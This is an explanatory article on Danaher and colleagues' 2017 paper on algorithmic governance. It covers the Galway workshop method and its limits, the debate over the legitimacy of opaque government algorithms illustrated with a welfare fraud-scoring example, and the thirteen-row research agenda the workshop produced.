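# "Algorithmic governance: Developing a research agenda through the power of collective intelligence" (Danaher et al., 2017)

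## What problem did the article set out to address?

*Algorithmic governance: Developing a research agenda through the power of collective intelligence*, by John Danaher, Michael Hogan and twelve colleagues, appeared in *Big Data & Society* (volume 4, issue 2) in September 2017. It reports on a workshop in Galway, Ireland, where fifteen people listed obstacles to good government by algorithm and proposed research on them. Seven of the authors, including Danaher and Hogan, worked at the National University of Ireland, Galway, six at other universities in Ireland and the United Kingdom, and one at IBM. The Irish Research Council and Galway's Whitaker Institute funded the work. In the month of the workshop, Danaher also announced a wider project, with funding from the same council, in the blog post *Algocracy and Transhumanism* (2016). That project was about the new forms of governance that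 technology makes possible and their implications for values such as freedom, privacy and equality.

### Governing by algorithm

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for turning an input into an output. Algorithmic governance is the use of algorithms, often trained on large datasets, by public or private bodies to steer, constrain or decide about people's behaviour. A more pointed name for it is "algocracy", a word the sociologist A. Aneesh coined for organising people through algorithms, rather than through prices, as markets do, or through laws and regulations, as bureaucracies do. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher applied the word to public decision-making and meant it neutrally. He was concerned about ordinary administrative systems that make it harder for people to take part in public decisions and to understand them, not about computers seizing power.

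Suppose a welfare office pays benefits to several hundred thousand people and can afford to investigate only a few of them. It buys a system that gives every claim a fraud score. Most writers on the subject, according to Danaher and colleagues, divide the working of such a system into four stages:

- **Collection.** The system gathers claim forms, tax records and employers' returns.
- **Processing.** An algorithm turns these records into a score for each claim.
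- **Use.** The office acts on the score, by sending an investigator or stopping a payment.
- **Feedback and learning.** The results of the investigations go back into the system and change how it scores the next claims.

The last stage feeds its results back into the earlier ones. This is risky because the office learns the truth only about the claims it investigated, so an early mistake about whom to suspect can go uncorrected for a long time.

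People can be involved in this loop to different degrees. The usual labels come from the debate about military robots, and the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale applied them to scoring systems. With a human *in* the loop, the system picks out claims only when an official asks for them, and the official decides what to do. With a human *on* the loop, the system scores claims continuously and issues notices by itself, while an official watches and can overrule it. With humans *out of* the loop, the system stops payments without anyone having looked at the case.

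How much it helps to have an official in the loop depends on how the scores are produced. In older systems, programmers wrote all the rules. One rule might flag any claim whose declared earnings fall more than a tenth below the employer's return, and a claimant or a judge could read that rule and dispute it. In machine learning, developers supply a learning procedure and a large stock of past cases, and training produces the rules. The resulting model may combine hundreds of factors in ways that no official chose. As Danaher pointed out in 2016, the official may then be unable to second-guess the model, because nobody can explain the basis of the score in ordinary language. This shift from written rules to trained ones was one of the original reasons for the workshop.

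Danaher and colleagues saw algorithmic governance as part of a long mechanisation of the state that sociologists have described since Max Weber. They judged the recent change to be mostly one of degree, in speed, scale and reach.

### Legitimacy and effectiveness

The article addresses how algorithmic governance systems can be both effective and legitimate. A system is effective if it achieves its policy goal, and legitimate if it is procedurally fair, open and unbiased in pursuing a goal that is itself legitimate.

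The welfare office's system could be effective without being legitimate, or the reverse. Suppose nine in ten of the claims it flags turn out to be fraudulent, but the office keeps the criteria secret and the model passes over equally suspicious claims from people born in the country. The system is effective, but its secrecy and unequal treatment make it illegitimate. If the office replaced it with a short published checklist that was the same for everyone, with a right of appeal, the new system would be legitimate, but it would catch hardly any fraudsters because they would read the checklist and fill in their forms accordingly.

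Danaher and colleagues chose these two concepts because they were broad, resembled those in earlier writing on the subject and were acceptable within mainstream liberal-democratic theory. They conceded that the choice might exclude more radical criticism. Their definition of legitimacy is also rather thin. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes the general complaint that critics of automated decision systems have largely invoked legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy about it. That complaint partly applies to Danaher and colleagues, who cite a philosophical encyclopedia entry and list the virtues of a good procedure but do not explain what gives anyone the right to rule by such a procedure.

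In his 2016 paper, Danaher defined legitimacy as the property that coercive public decision-making must have to exercise rightful authority over people. He favoured a mixed account in which both procedures and outcomes count. If only outcomes mattered, cruel treatment of a witness could be acceptable whenever it produced more accurate evidence, while a purely procedural account would accept a respectful process that reliably led to bad decisions. The 2017 article in effect treats outcomes as a matter of effectiveness instead.

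### The threat of algocracy

In the same 2016 paper, Danaher argued that opacity, the difficulty of knowing how a system reaches its outputs, is a political problem in its own right. He distinguished it from the more familiar worry about covert data collection. A claimant might have consented to every use of her records and still not know why the office stopped her payments.

He built the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better than others at identifying good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund objected that the rest of the public must be able to understand and accept the reasons behind the decisions that bind them. Danaher put algorithms in the place of the experts. A government adopts a system because it is faster and more accurate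 than its staff, comes to defer to it, and ends up with decisions that nobody can follow. In short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Therefore reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher thought the first premise held for the welfare office because respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they can scrutinise the factors behind a coercive decision, though not every technical detail. In his view, it is not enough for claimants to know that the system looks for likely fraud.

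One reply to the second premise is that governments could simply buy systems people can understand. Danaher saw three obstacles: trade secrets and official secrecy protect many algorithms, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm is built on many older ones. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* gives a less pessimistic account. Many decision systems use fairly readable models such as decision trees, and there are promising methods for explaining individual outputs of the complex ones. The premise is therefore true of only some systems, and a welfare office has some choice about which kind it gets, though choosing an understandable one may reduce accuracy.

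Danaher did not recommend resistance, which would mean blocking or dismantling algocratic systems. The technology is already widespread, and giving it up would mean losing substantial benefits. Understaffed tax agencies, for instance, miss patterns of evasion that an algorithm could find. Automation might also be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, an argument he took from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky but did not fully endorse.

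He then went through four ways of keeping the systems and preserving human participation, and found each wanting by itself:

- **Human review.** European data protection law already required it for some automated decisions. It fails where the reviewer cannot interpret the system, and where only experts can, it hands power to the experts.
- **Cognitive enhancement of citizens by drugs or implants.** Modest enhancement might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but some systems would remain beyond both.
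- **"Sousveillance", in which citizens turn recording devices on the authorities.** This gathers more data and explains none of it.
- **A personal algorithm for every citizen, to interpret the official ones.** Danaher's evidence here was chess, where the mixed human-computer teams that did best were those in which the human deferred to the machine.

He thought some combination of review and enhancement the most viable course, and was pessimistic about getting the enhancement in time.

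Volkov replied nine years later in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), Volkov accepts that opacity can remove legitimacy, but only because opaque government leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate therefore needs a new argument.

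Volkov's account of how opacity causes harm is plausible, and Danaher could accept much of it, since his own defence of comprehension rests on what the state owes its citizens. The account also fits a real case. The District Court of The Hague held that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the interference was not transparent or foreseeable enough. *The contractual vacuum* concludes from the ruling that opacity can itself be a failure of legality, but the court tied the failure to the right to private life.

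The main obstacle for Volkov is a view like the one Lazar presents in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022). Lazar holds that legitimacy consists partly in publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that power over them is being exercised legitimately. If he is right, an opaque system is defective even before it has wronged anybody. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, but relies on the claim that people will experience unexplained decisions as arbitrary. That is mostly a claim about what the public will believe, and it does not refute Volkov's argument.

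His claim that algorithms escape the usual obligations applies more narrowly, to a political system that an algorithm oversees. In the welfare office, an agency chose the software and stops the payments, and it owes the claimant reasons whatever software it used. Danaher's definition of algocracy includes systems like this, where officials remain in place. So the reply improves Danaher's explanation of why opacity matters, but most of his argument still holds for the systems that governments actually run.

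### Two earlier frameworks

By 2017 there was plenty of writing on what could go wrong with algorithmic governance. Danaher and colleagues singled out two attempts to organize this writing.

Zarsky's *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (2016) was meant to give policymakers and scholars a comprehensive framework for the policy concerns these decisions raise. It starts from two properties of algorithmic decisions, that they can be automated and that they can be opaque, and sorts the objections into those about efficiency and those about fairness. Danaher drew the taxonomy as a tree, which Zarsky approved, and explained it in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), using Zarsky's example of credit scoring.

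The efficiency branch covers objections that algorithmic predictions may be inaccurate, because the data may be wrong or human behaviour may be too hard to predict. Zarsky found these objections relatively weak, because errors in large datasets can cancel out and the predictions should be compared with a bank employee's hunch, which may be worse.

The fairness branch contains more objections. One is that algorithmic systems can transfer wealth unfairly, from consumers to firms, between consumers, or away from groups that discrimination law protects. Another is that they can be arbitrary, as when two people with seemingly identical records get different scores. A third is that they can harm autonomy, by using data without consent or by being too complex for the people they affect to take any meaningful part. Zarsky thought this last objection the hardest to answer, because transparency and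 rights of appeal would relieve only some of the harm. It is close to Danaher's own worry about participation and comprehension.

*Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (online in 2016, in print in 2017), by the geographer Rob Kitchin, discusses how to study algorithms. Danaher and colleagues summarise his research focus as how policy becomes code. Kitchin describes a broader process, in which programmers translate any "task or problem" into a structured set of rules, and then those rules into source code. In the welfare office, somebody has to define "suspicious claim" in terms a computer can calculate, and makes a good deal of policy in doing so.

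Kitchin named three challenges in studying algorithms. First, companies and agencies keep their code closed. Second, an algorithm is usually combined with hundreds of others, so probably no single programmer understands the whole system. Third, algorithms keep changing as their makers revise them and their users' behaviour changes, so a study of one version is only a snapshot. He then assessed six research approaches and advised researchers to combine them.

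| Approach | What the researcher does | Difficulty, according to Kitchin |
|---|---|---|
| Examining code | Takes the rules apart, or traces them through successive versions | Code is often a tangle, and few social scientists can read it |
| Writing code reflexively | Turns a task into code and records the choices made | Subjective, and often remote from systems that affect people |
| Reverse engineering | Feeds in dummy data and compares the outputs | Gives only "fuzzy glimpses" of the workings |
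| Interviewing or observing coders | Asks or watches how a team makes its decisions | Two long studies of this kind left the algorithms themselves unexamined |
| Unpacking the wider system | Studies the laws, contracts, institutions and money around the code | A large job, better suited to a team |
| Studying effects in the world | Observes how people use, resist or repurpose a system | Needs detailed observation across different users and settings |

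Danaher and colleagues found both frameworks useful but had the same two complaints about each. The weaker complaint is that a single scholar devised each framework. Each scholar did sort the material alone, but Zarsky was classifying objections that many people had raised, and Kitchin was synthesising a literature from several disciplines.

The complaint about content is stronger. Zarsky mapped the problems but proposed no research programme to go with them. Kitchin listed research methods, but his three challenges are obstacles to *studying* algorithms, and he did not connect his methods to a full map of what can go wrong when governments use algorithms. A researcher worried about the welfare office's scores could learn from Zarsky that they might be arbitrary, and from Kitchin how to run dummy claims through the system, but would have to work out alone which method suited which problem.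 Danaher and colleagues wanted a single framework that linked problems to methods, and they held a workshop so that people with varied backgrounds could develop it together.

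## How did the workshop turn fifteen people's ideas into an agenda?

On 18 March 2016, Danaher and his Galway colleague Rónán Kennedy chaired a one-day conference in Galway called "Algorithmic Governance: What is Missing from the Debate?" Speakers gave short papers, and the workshop followed. Danaher ran it with Hogan, a psychologist who had already used the same family of methods to study subjects such as national well-being and why people listen to music.

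### The participants

Danaher and Kennedy chose the guests for their research interests and expertise, and tried to get a spread of disciplines and a reasonable balance of men and women. They invited 20 people and 15 took part, ten men and five women. They had aimed for at least one-third women, which they admitted was less than ideal. Two of the 15 had answered an advertisement. Most of those who declined said they could not take the time away.

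Fourteen of the fifteen participants worked at universities. The other worked for a company with a commercial interest in the technology, but took part in a personal capacity. Between them they covered nine fields, from computer science and law to geography and library science. Some also had practical experience beyond their current jobs. One was a former elected official, several had worked in the civil service, and three had a programming background and had worked in industry. The organisers did not look for people who had been affected by an algorithm's decision, such as claimants whose benefits had stopped.

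### From emails to a table

The workshop used interactive management, a method that the systems theorist John Warfield developed from the 1970s for groups facing complex problems. Its main rule is that participants supply all the ideas, while facilitators choose and run the procedures for producing, clarifying and arranging them. City councils have used it to agree on budget cuts, and the US Department of Defense has used it to improve its purchasing. As far as Danaher and colleagues knew, nobody had applied it to algorithmic governance before.

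The procedure is easiest to understand by following one idea through it. The idea in this example comes from a workshop participant, a lawyer who has advised the welfare office with the fraud-scoring system. She and her idea are invented, but the workshop did use these steps.

Before the event, the facilitators emailed everyone a short statement of context and one question: what are the barriers to legitimate and effective algorithmic governance? Each person sent back five answers. This was a modified nominal group technique, in which people write ideas alone before the group pools and clarifies them. One of the lawyer's five answers is "Officials who buy scoring systems cannot tell whether the supplier's accuracy figures are any good."

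Three coders then sorted 57 statements into categories by paired comparison. They compared statements two at a time, grouped related ones, and named each group only after forming it. They put the lawyer's statement with one about ministers who struggle with statistics, and apart from one about secret code. The label for her group, "capacity among public servants and representatives", is a real one from the article. The finished chart, called a field representation, had twelve labelled categories. The article adds a thirteenth heading for the difficulty of working across disciplines.

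At the workshop, the statements hung on the walls, and the group spent the first hour discussing them one by one, solely to clarify what each one meant. For example, a computer scientist might ask the lawyer whether she meant that officials lack the training to read the figures or that suppliers refuse to hand over their test results. She would answer that she meant the suppliers' refusal.

Two hours of ideawriting followed, under two trained facilitators. Participants now had to propose research, with methods, that would help people understand the barriers and deal with them. They wrote on sheets of paper, exchanged the sheets across a table, read them in silence and added to them. For example, one person might write "interview procurement staff", the next might add a comparison with buyers in private firms, and a third might suggest getting the contracts through freedom of information requests.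 After the writing, participants discussed the whole set and presented ideas in turn to the facilitators.

Afterwards the team transcribed the sheets and condensed them into a table of barriers, research questions and proposed studies. Danaher and colleagues count at least 48 questions and 65 "research applications" in it. The lawyer's idea would probably have gone under the table's question of whether politicians and public servants understand how algorithmic governance systems work. The table pairs this question with a proposal to combine freedom of information requests with case studies of competence failures and successes. Her point about suppliers withholding their test results would have been lost.

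### Gaps in the procedure

The lawyer's point got lost partly because the statements were sorted before anyone had clarified them. Danaher and colleagues say that the sorting took place before the meeting, and they do not mention moving any statement afterwards. Hers would have stayed under officials' competence, although what she meant belongs under opacity or under the clash between commercial and public interests.

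Fifteen people giving five answers each makes 75 barriers, but the article lists 57 and does not explain the difference. Some people not replying can't be the only reason, since 57 is not a multiple of five. Perhaps some people sent fewer than five answers, or the facilitators merged duplicates, which would be normal practice. If they did merge them, they discarded the number of people who had independently named each barrier, which would have been a rough measure of how much it worried the group.

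The article describes the coders as "interdependent", meaning that they worked together. Researchers who sort statements often work separately first and then report how far they agreed, so that readers can judge whether other people would have arrived at similar categories. The article gives no such figure. It is also unclear how thoroughly the coders compared the 57 statements, which make 1,596 possible pairs. The coders drew up the twelve categories, although Danaher and colleagues write that the participants identified them. Another three coders might have ended up with nine or sixteen categories.

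Nobody at the workshop ranked the ideas, although the nominal group technique usually ends with a vote. The expert panel in *A framework to improve quality of hospital-based physiotherapy* also began with silent writing, in six rounds, but each member then took ten minutes to pick the best ideas on one form. The panel spent half an hour looking for consensus and put the surviving ideas into a decision matrix. Such a process could show a researcher with money for one project where to begin, whereas the Galway table lists 65 options of apparently equal standing. In the organisers' defence, a research field doesn't need a single plan the way a hospital service does, and a vote among fifteen people might mostly have reflected which disciplines were in the room.

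Given the article's claims, the most important omission is interpretive structural modelling, the interactive management tool for mapping how problems depend on one another. A group considers the problems in pairs and decides whether the first makes the second worse, and software assembles the answers into a diagram. Danaher and colleagues list the tool but did not use it, even though they call their barriers interdependent. In the lawyer's case, for example, if officials misjudge accuracy figures because suppliers keep the test data secret, training the officials will achieve little until somebody deals with the secrecy. The table puts these two problems in separate rows and does not connect them. Comparing the twelve categories would take 132 questions, or fewer once the software inferred some answers from others, so the exercise would probably have needed another session.

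### Writing compared with talking

Danaher and colleagues acknowledge in a note that groups can converge too much and can rely on what everybody knows at the expense of what only one member knows. They add that the designers of their techniques had such problems in mind. There is a good deal of experimental evidence on this, most of it about how many ideas people produce.

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, was wrong to claim in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, describe the first test of this claim, from 1958. Subjects brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, removed the duplicates, and compared this "nominal" group with a real one. Later researchers made the same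 comparison many times. Four people talking produce only about half as many ideas as four people working alone, according to a review by Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014) explains that the major cause is that people have to take turns to speak.

This strongly supports emailing the question in advance. The organisers would probably have collected fewer barriers if they had opened the day by asking fifteen people to call them out.

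The case for ideawriting is less settled. The article cites Paulus and Yang (2000), *Idea Generation in Groups*, an experiment in which groups of four wrote uses for a paper clip on slips of paper and passed them round for the others to read. The groups produced more ideas than the same number of students working alone, and they stayed ahead in a later session when everyone worked individually. Jarrett (2009), *Forget brainstorming*, describes the technique in more detail. Participants put a slip in the middle of the table once it holds four ideas, then recall as many ideas as they can, and finally work alone for 15 minutes. As the article describes it, the Galway session included the exchange of sheets but not the recall or the individual work.

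Goldenberg, Larson and Wiley (2013), in *Goal instructions, response format, and idea generation in groups*, suspected that groups had produced more ideas than pooled individuals in several such experiments because the two had recorded their ideas in different formats. They asked people for ways to improve their university, and groups produced more ideas only when the formats differed. So some of the benefit that Paulus and Yang found may have come from writing ideas on slips of paper rather than from sharing them.

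Paulus and colleagues still recommend writing, and they report a workshop in which it yielded twice as many ideas as talking in a short session. *Asynchronous brainstorming in an industrial setting* (2015) also supports using it at work, provided that people alternate between shared sessions and working alone. But Paulus and colleagues found no study that varied the size of a writing group, and they suspect that bigger groups lose time to reading. The Galway group had fifteen members, and Danaher and colleagues do not mention dividing them into smaller groups. Silent writing was probably a better choice than open discussion, but it is much less clear whether it was better than a second round of emails.

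Writing may also give junior people a fairer hearing, though perhaps only until discussion begins. *A Behavioral Intervention to Improve Group-Based Diagnostic Quality and Educational Experience* compared brainstorming with "brain-writing" among trainee neurologists discussing cases. Second-year trainees spoke later than their seniors (an average place in the speaking order of 3.16 against 2.32), and writing did not significantly change this. They also named fewer diagnostic tests aloud, averaging 1.10 against 3.51 for third-years and 4.13 for fourth-years. Writing weakened the link between seniority and the number of tests named, but second-years still named the fewest.

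There is less evidence about the quality of ideas. Goldenberg and colleagues also varied the instructions. People told to build on earlier ideas gave more practical answers, and people told to range freely covered more categories. When people got both instructions, the real groups covered fewer categories than individuals whose ideas were pooled. The Galway organisers wanted a comprehensive map but used a technique in which people add to each other's suggestions. That could have made the proposals more practical but less varied.

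In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (2014), narrow problems led to more creative ideas than broad ones, which favours the organisers' decision to split a very broad question into categories before asking for research proposals. In *Structuring Electronic Brainstorming Tasks to Improve Group Creativity*, Van Eeckhout, Michinov and Le Rudulier found that people who produced ideas serially in a digital environment elaborated on one another's ideas more than people who produced them freely, regardless of the number and quality of the ideas. But more elaboration doesn't necessarily mean better ideas, and none of these experiments had specialists writing a research agenda, where it may take years to find out whether a question was a good one.

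Danaher and colleagues rely heavily on numbers to defend their method. They compare their totals with Kitchin's much shorter lists and conclude that their framework is more comprehensive. However, fifteen people will produce a longer list than one person by almost any method. Their stronger argument is about content. The participants connected unfairness and inefficiency to areas such as recruitment and education, and proposed some unusual methods. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this came from the procedure and how much from inviting fifteen well-informed people.

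### Objections and replies

Danaher and colleagues discuss three criticisms, partly in response to the article's reviewers.

The organisers themselves point out that algorithmic systems may disproportionately harm ethnic, sexual and other minorities and disabled people, and that they did not select anyone to represent these groups. They concede that this may have left gaps. They say they invited academics because they wanted an agenda useful to academic researchers, and that others can repeat the exercise with different people. A reviewer added that not every academic has time to travel to a workshop. The organisers replied that they had held it during working hours and outside the Irish teaching term, and that just over a third of the participants were local.

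The defence conflates the people who will use an agenda with the people who know what should be in it. Academics may well be the right readers for a list of questions about welfare algorithms, but a claimant who has spent months trying to get a wrong score corrected is likely to know of obstacles that no professor would think to write down. The organisers could easily have emailed their question to a few claimants' organisations.

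Several reviewers made the second criticism, that radical perspectives seemed to be missing. The mainstream liberal framing of the emailed question may have been one reason. Such a framing can exclude views like those of John Morison, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast and one of the article's co-authors. In his conference paper *Algorithmic Governmentality* (2016), published by the Society for Computers and Law, he argues that government by data changes what governing is. If the state can infer what people want from records of their behaviour, it no longer needs to consult them or hold elections. He asks, "why does it matter what any individual says or votes?" Morison calls the result a false emancipation. It looks like the ultimate democracy because the data seem to include everyone, but it replaces individuals and their opinions with a pattern in a very large dataset.

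This is hard to express as a barrier to legitimate and effective algorithmic governance. The welfare office might stop consulting claimants because its model predicts their needs more accurately than they can describe them. Morison would object even if the model were unbiased and open to inspection, because the decision would no longer be political. He would not want researchers to remove the obstacles to such a system.

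Danaher and colleagues reply that they encouraged participants to question the frame, that several of the statements on the walls were explicitly radical, and that the discussion of papers like Morison's carried over into the workshop. They add that radical researchers can take up many of the questions in the table. The workshop did include radical ideas, but the final condensing seems to have removed much of their content. In the text, participants propose studying how ethics appears in the language of "agency, depoliticisation, and hegemony". The corresponding entry in the table is a linguistic analysis of how people talk about Big Data and algorithmic governance. Radical researchers could carry out that study, but it no longer requires any attention to power.

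The last criticism, from another reviewer, is that it was ironic to study algorithmic governance by a method that itself resembles an algorithm. Danaher and colleagues accept the irony but distinguish two senses of the word. Their workshop was algorithmic in the broad sense that it followed rules, while the agenda concerns only algorithms in the narrow sense of automated, computerised systems. The distinction is sound, since the coders' decisions did not affect anyone's benefits. Danaher and colleagues also allow that one could study whether a method like theirs eases or worsens the worries about automated systems. Such a study would need the original statements, which they keep on file, because the article prints only a sample.

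## What does the agenda ask researchers to find out?

A table lists the workshop's 48 research questions and 65 proposals for research in thirteen rows, one for each barrier and one for interdisciplinarity. The barriers fall fairly naturally into four groups, although Danaher and colleagues do not group them. The groups concern the systems themselves, people's attitudes, people's capacity to deal with the systems, and institutions and rights.

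| Group | Barrier | Main question | One proposed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Opacity of algorithms | How do the systems work, and can anyone measure their transparency? | Build an index of algorithmic transparency |
| Systems | Technological uncertainty | Do people understand how unpredictably technology develops? | Get all the documents on one system and trace how it changed before it came into use |
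| Attitudes | Techno-utopianism | How widespread is it? | Analyse politicians' speeches |
| Attitudes | Techno-pessimism | When is it justified? | Study earlier periods of pessimism about technology in government |
| Attitudes | Ethical awareness | How much do coders, politicians and the public know about the ethical issues? | Survey, interview and test all three groups |
| Capacity | Technologists | Do they understand the legal and governance systems they deal with? | Give them quizzes on law and regulation |
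| Capacity | Public servants and representatives | Do they understand how the systems work? | Compare government agencies with private firms |
| Capacity | Lawyers and legal systems | Are gaps opening up in regulation? | Hold mock trials of new kinds of case |
| Institutions and rights | Legal and institutional complexity | Does computerisation make bureaucracies more complex? | Compare how key people think a system works with how it really works |
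| Institutions and rights | Commercial against public interests | Do people overlook the clash of values between public and private bodies? | Analyse government policy documents and suppliers' brochures |
| Institutions and rights | Effective governance against individual rights | Are governments pursuing effectiveness at the expense of rights and fairness? | Survey the public on what effective governance means |
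| Institutions and rights | Privacy and informed consent | Do people know how the systems use their data? | Survey attitudes to convenience and the protection of rights |
| Research itself | Interdisciplinarity | How can disciplines work together successfully? | Study existing projects that combine disciplines |

Half of the twelve barriers, those under attitudes and capacity, are about what people think, know or can do. This emphasis strongly influenced the methods that participants proposed.

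### The systems

Participants blamed opacity on the systems' complexity, deliberate secrecy, and limited understanding among the public and governments. They wanted to know how programmers write the algorithms, whether outsiders can decode them, and how the algorithms affect the people subject to them. One proposal was to watch programmers at work, through live-streaming services such as Periscope or at hackathons. This would be cheap, but a team building a government's fraud-detection system is unlikely to broadcast its work. Kitchin found a similar problem with studying open-source code. It is easier to obtain, but it excludes the proprietary algorithms that matter most for holding algorithmic governance to account.

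One participant made the most ambitious proposal under this heading, an index of algorithmic transparency modelled on the political indexes of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Researchers would develop the index with an organisation of that kind, and could use it to compare the welfare office with other agencies and see whether the office became more open over time.

Danaher and colleagues do not explain what the index would measure, though this would affect which offices score well. If it gave points for publishing source code and the results of accuracy tests, a welfare office that published a model with hundreds of factors would score well, although its claimants would understand their fraud scores no better than before. If researchers instead asked claimants to explain why the office had stopped their payments, an office with a short checklist would probably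 do best. Averaging the two measures could hide either secrecy or poor comprehension.

Transparency International's best-known index is also a doubtful model, because it ranks countries by how corrupt experts and businesspeople perceive them to be. Few people outside the welfare office know enough about its software for their perceptions to be useful. A score might also soon be out of date, since according to Kitchin, companies such as Google and Facebook may run dozens of versions of an algorithm at once.

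Technological uncertainty covers two problems: technology develops in ways that are hard to predict, and the public and policymakers may lack understanding of it or interest in it. Participants proposed interviews and focus groups to study the lack of understanding. To study the unpredictability, they suggested using a freedom of information request to get every document about a completed system and trace how it changed between development and use. In the welfare office, the documents might show a change that interviews with the programmers alone would not reveal, such as managers turning a score that the designers meant as a rough guide for investigators into an automatic trigger for stopping payments.

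### Attitudes

Participants saw both too much and too little enthusiasm for technology as barriers. Naively optimistic politicians may rush to adopt a system without thinking about its biases. Pessimism can also do harm, for example if fear of technology leaves some groups at a disadvantage.

To study techno-utopianism, participants suggested counting how often politicians' speeches take up ideas from popular science, and tracking the emotional tone of writing about technology over many years. Danaher and colleagues concede that researchers would first need to define techno-utopianism and find a way to measure it. This would be difficult because a minister who promises that a fraud-detection system will save €50 million may be too optimistic about technology or may be relying on a sound forecast, and a researcher cannot tell which without knowing how well the system works.

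Participants did recognise this problem for pessimism, since their five questions about it include when it is justified. They also proposed developing a validated measure of pessimism, finding out how common it is among regulators, and looking for its causes, which might include bad experiences, age, lack of knowledge or "data protection hype". They did not ask when optimism is justified.

The article is inconsistent about one of these proposals. In the text, defamation and damage to people's credit are possible harms of algorithmic governance, which researchers would investigate when studying pessimism about a particular technology. The table lists them as harms "resulting from techno-pessimism". The text is almost certainly right, because a false fraud score could easily damage a claimant's credit, while it is hard to see how pessimism about technology would do so.

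Ethical awareness has eight proposals, more than any other barrier. Participants wanted to test coders, politicians and the public on their knowledge of ethical issues, and to study the development of medical ethics as a possible precedent. But a programmer who does well on an ethics test may still build whatever the client orders. The proposal to examine how data scientists and politicians actually make ethical decisions would be more useful.

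### Capacity

Participants raised seven questions about the capacity of public servants and elected representatives, more than about any other barrier. They worried mainly that politicians are weak at mathematics and that public bodies lack the skills to buy and run information systems. They asked what "capacity" and "competence" mean in public service, and how much of each the key decision-makers need. They also asked whom the public service hires to deal with these systems, how competence problems arise, and how officials answer for mistakes.

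For the definitions, participants proposed focus groups in which public servants would sort and refine the possible meanings. This is a sensible start, because the word covers different abilities. *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness* distinguishes several kinds of administrative capacity, including delivery, regulatory and analytical capacity. The welfare office might be good at paying people on time but have nobody who can check a supplier's figures. However, public servants shouldn't be the only people consulted, since they would be helping to set the standard by which researchers later judge them.

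The other proposals include interviews about the levels of competence needed, comparisons between agencies, studies of where graduates work, and case studies of past failures and successes. These could show, for example, that the office has no statistician because private firms pay more. They are less suited to showing whether the officials understand the software, because people often misjudge their own understanding.

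It would be better to test officials directly, by showing them a supplier's figures and asking what they would want to know before buying. Suppose the office handles 200,000 claims, of which 4,000 are fraudulent, and a supplier offers a system that catches 3,600 of the fraudulent claims but also flags 9,800 honest ones. The supplier can truthfully advertise the system as about 95% accurate, since it classifies 189,800 claims correctly. Yet nearly three in four of the claims it flags are honest, and a system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Participants proposed tests of programmers' legal knowledge, but no equivalent test of officials' knowledge of statistics.

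Participants worried that technologists may not know the law, may be unaware of their own biases and may be hostile to outsiders. Besides the quizzes, participants suggested finding out how far coders make design decisions to protect themselves from lawsuits. This is a good question because programmers may be responding to incentives that more training would not necessarily change.

For lawyers and legal systems, participants suggested mock trials, which could expose gaps in the law before they affect a real claimant. They also proposed reviewing existing code and classifying its errors as technical or legal. A misplaced decimal point in the fraud system would be a technical error. The error would be legal if the system correctly applied a rule based on a misreading of the benefits legislation, and a programmer checking the code against its specification would not find it.

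### Institutions and rights

The barrier closest to the article's central problem is the conflict between effective governance and individual rights. Participants feared that governments would focus on effectiveness and neglect rights and fair treatment. They asked whether this is already happening, how inequality and bias get into algorithmic governance, and how technology could improve transparency and public participation. The table lists four kinds of proposed study: more case studies of biased systems, a survey of what people understand by effective governance, case studies of programmes such as smart cities, and trials of alternatives such as blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard for any one party to alter.

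The survey could show how much speed or accuracy people would give up for fairness, but not whether the welfare office is violating anyone's rights, since a majority may be content with a system that mistreats a few thousand claimants. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* warns against the similar mistake of confusing legitimacy with public acceptance.

Case studies are more promising for the question about bias, provided that they use evidence suited to the kind of bias. In his IEET post, Danaher distinguishes three ways an algorithm can disadvantage a protected group. It may explicitly use a characteristic such as race, its designers may have built in their own prejudices, or it may have an unequal effect for some unknown reason. Someone with access to the algorithm's rules could detect the explicit use of race, and a study of the design team might uncover prejudice. An unequal effect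 with no known cause will show up only in data on what happened to different groups, so a case study based only on interviews could miss it.

The rights question should also cover more than bias. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly flagged black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just without this difference. People could still object to detaining someone for a crime that has not happened, or to a prediction that the defendant cannot understand or challenge. He thinks research has focused too much on differences between groups. The agenda is broader, since it mentions individual rights separately from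 bias, but none of its 48 questions mentions appeals, which might be the first concern of a claimant whose payments have stopped because of a wrong score.

The heading also suggests a trade-off between effectiveness and rights, which may not exist. Narayanan describes hiring software whose suppliers advertise that it has passed audits for bias. As far as he knows, they have never let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. One tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after someone digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. If software like this doesn't work, it undermines applicants' rights without making hiring more effective. Researchers should therefore find out whether a system achieves its goal before they ask which rights it undermines.

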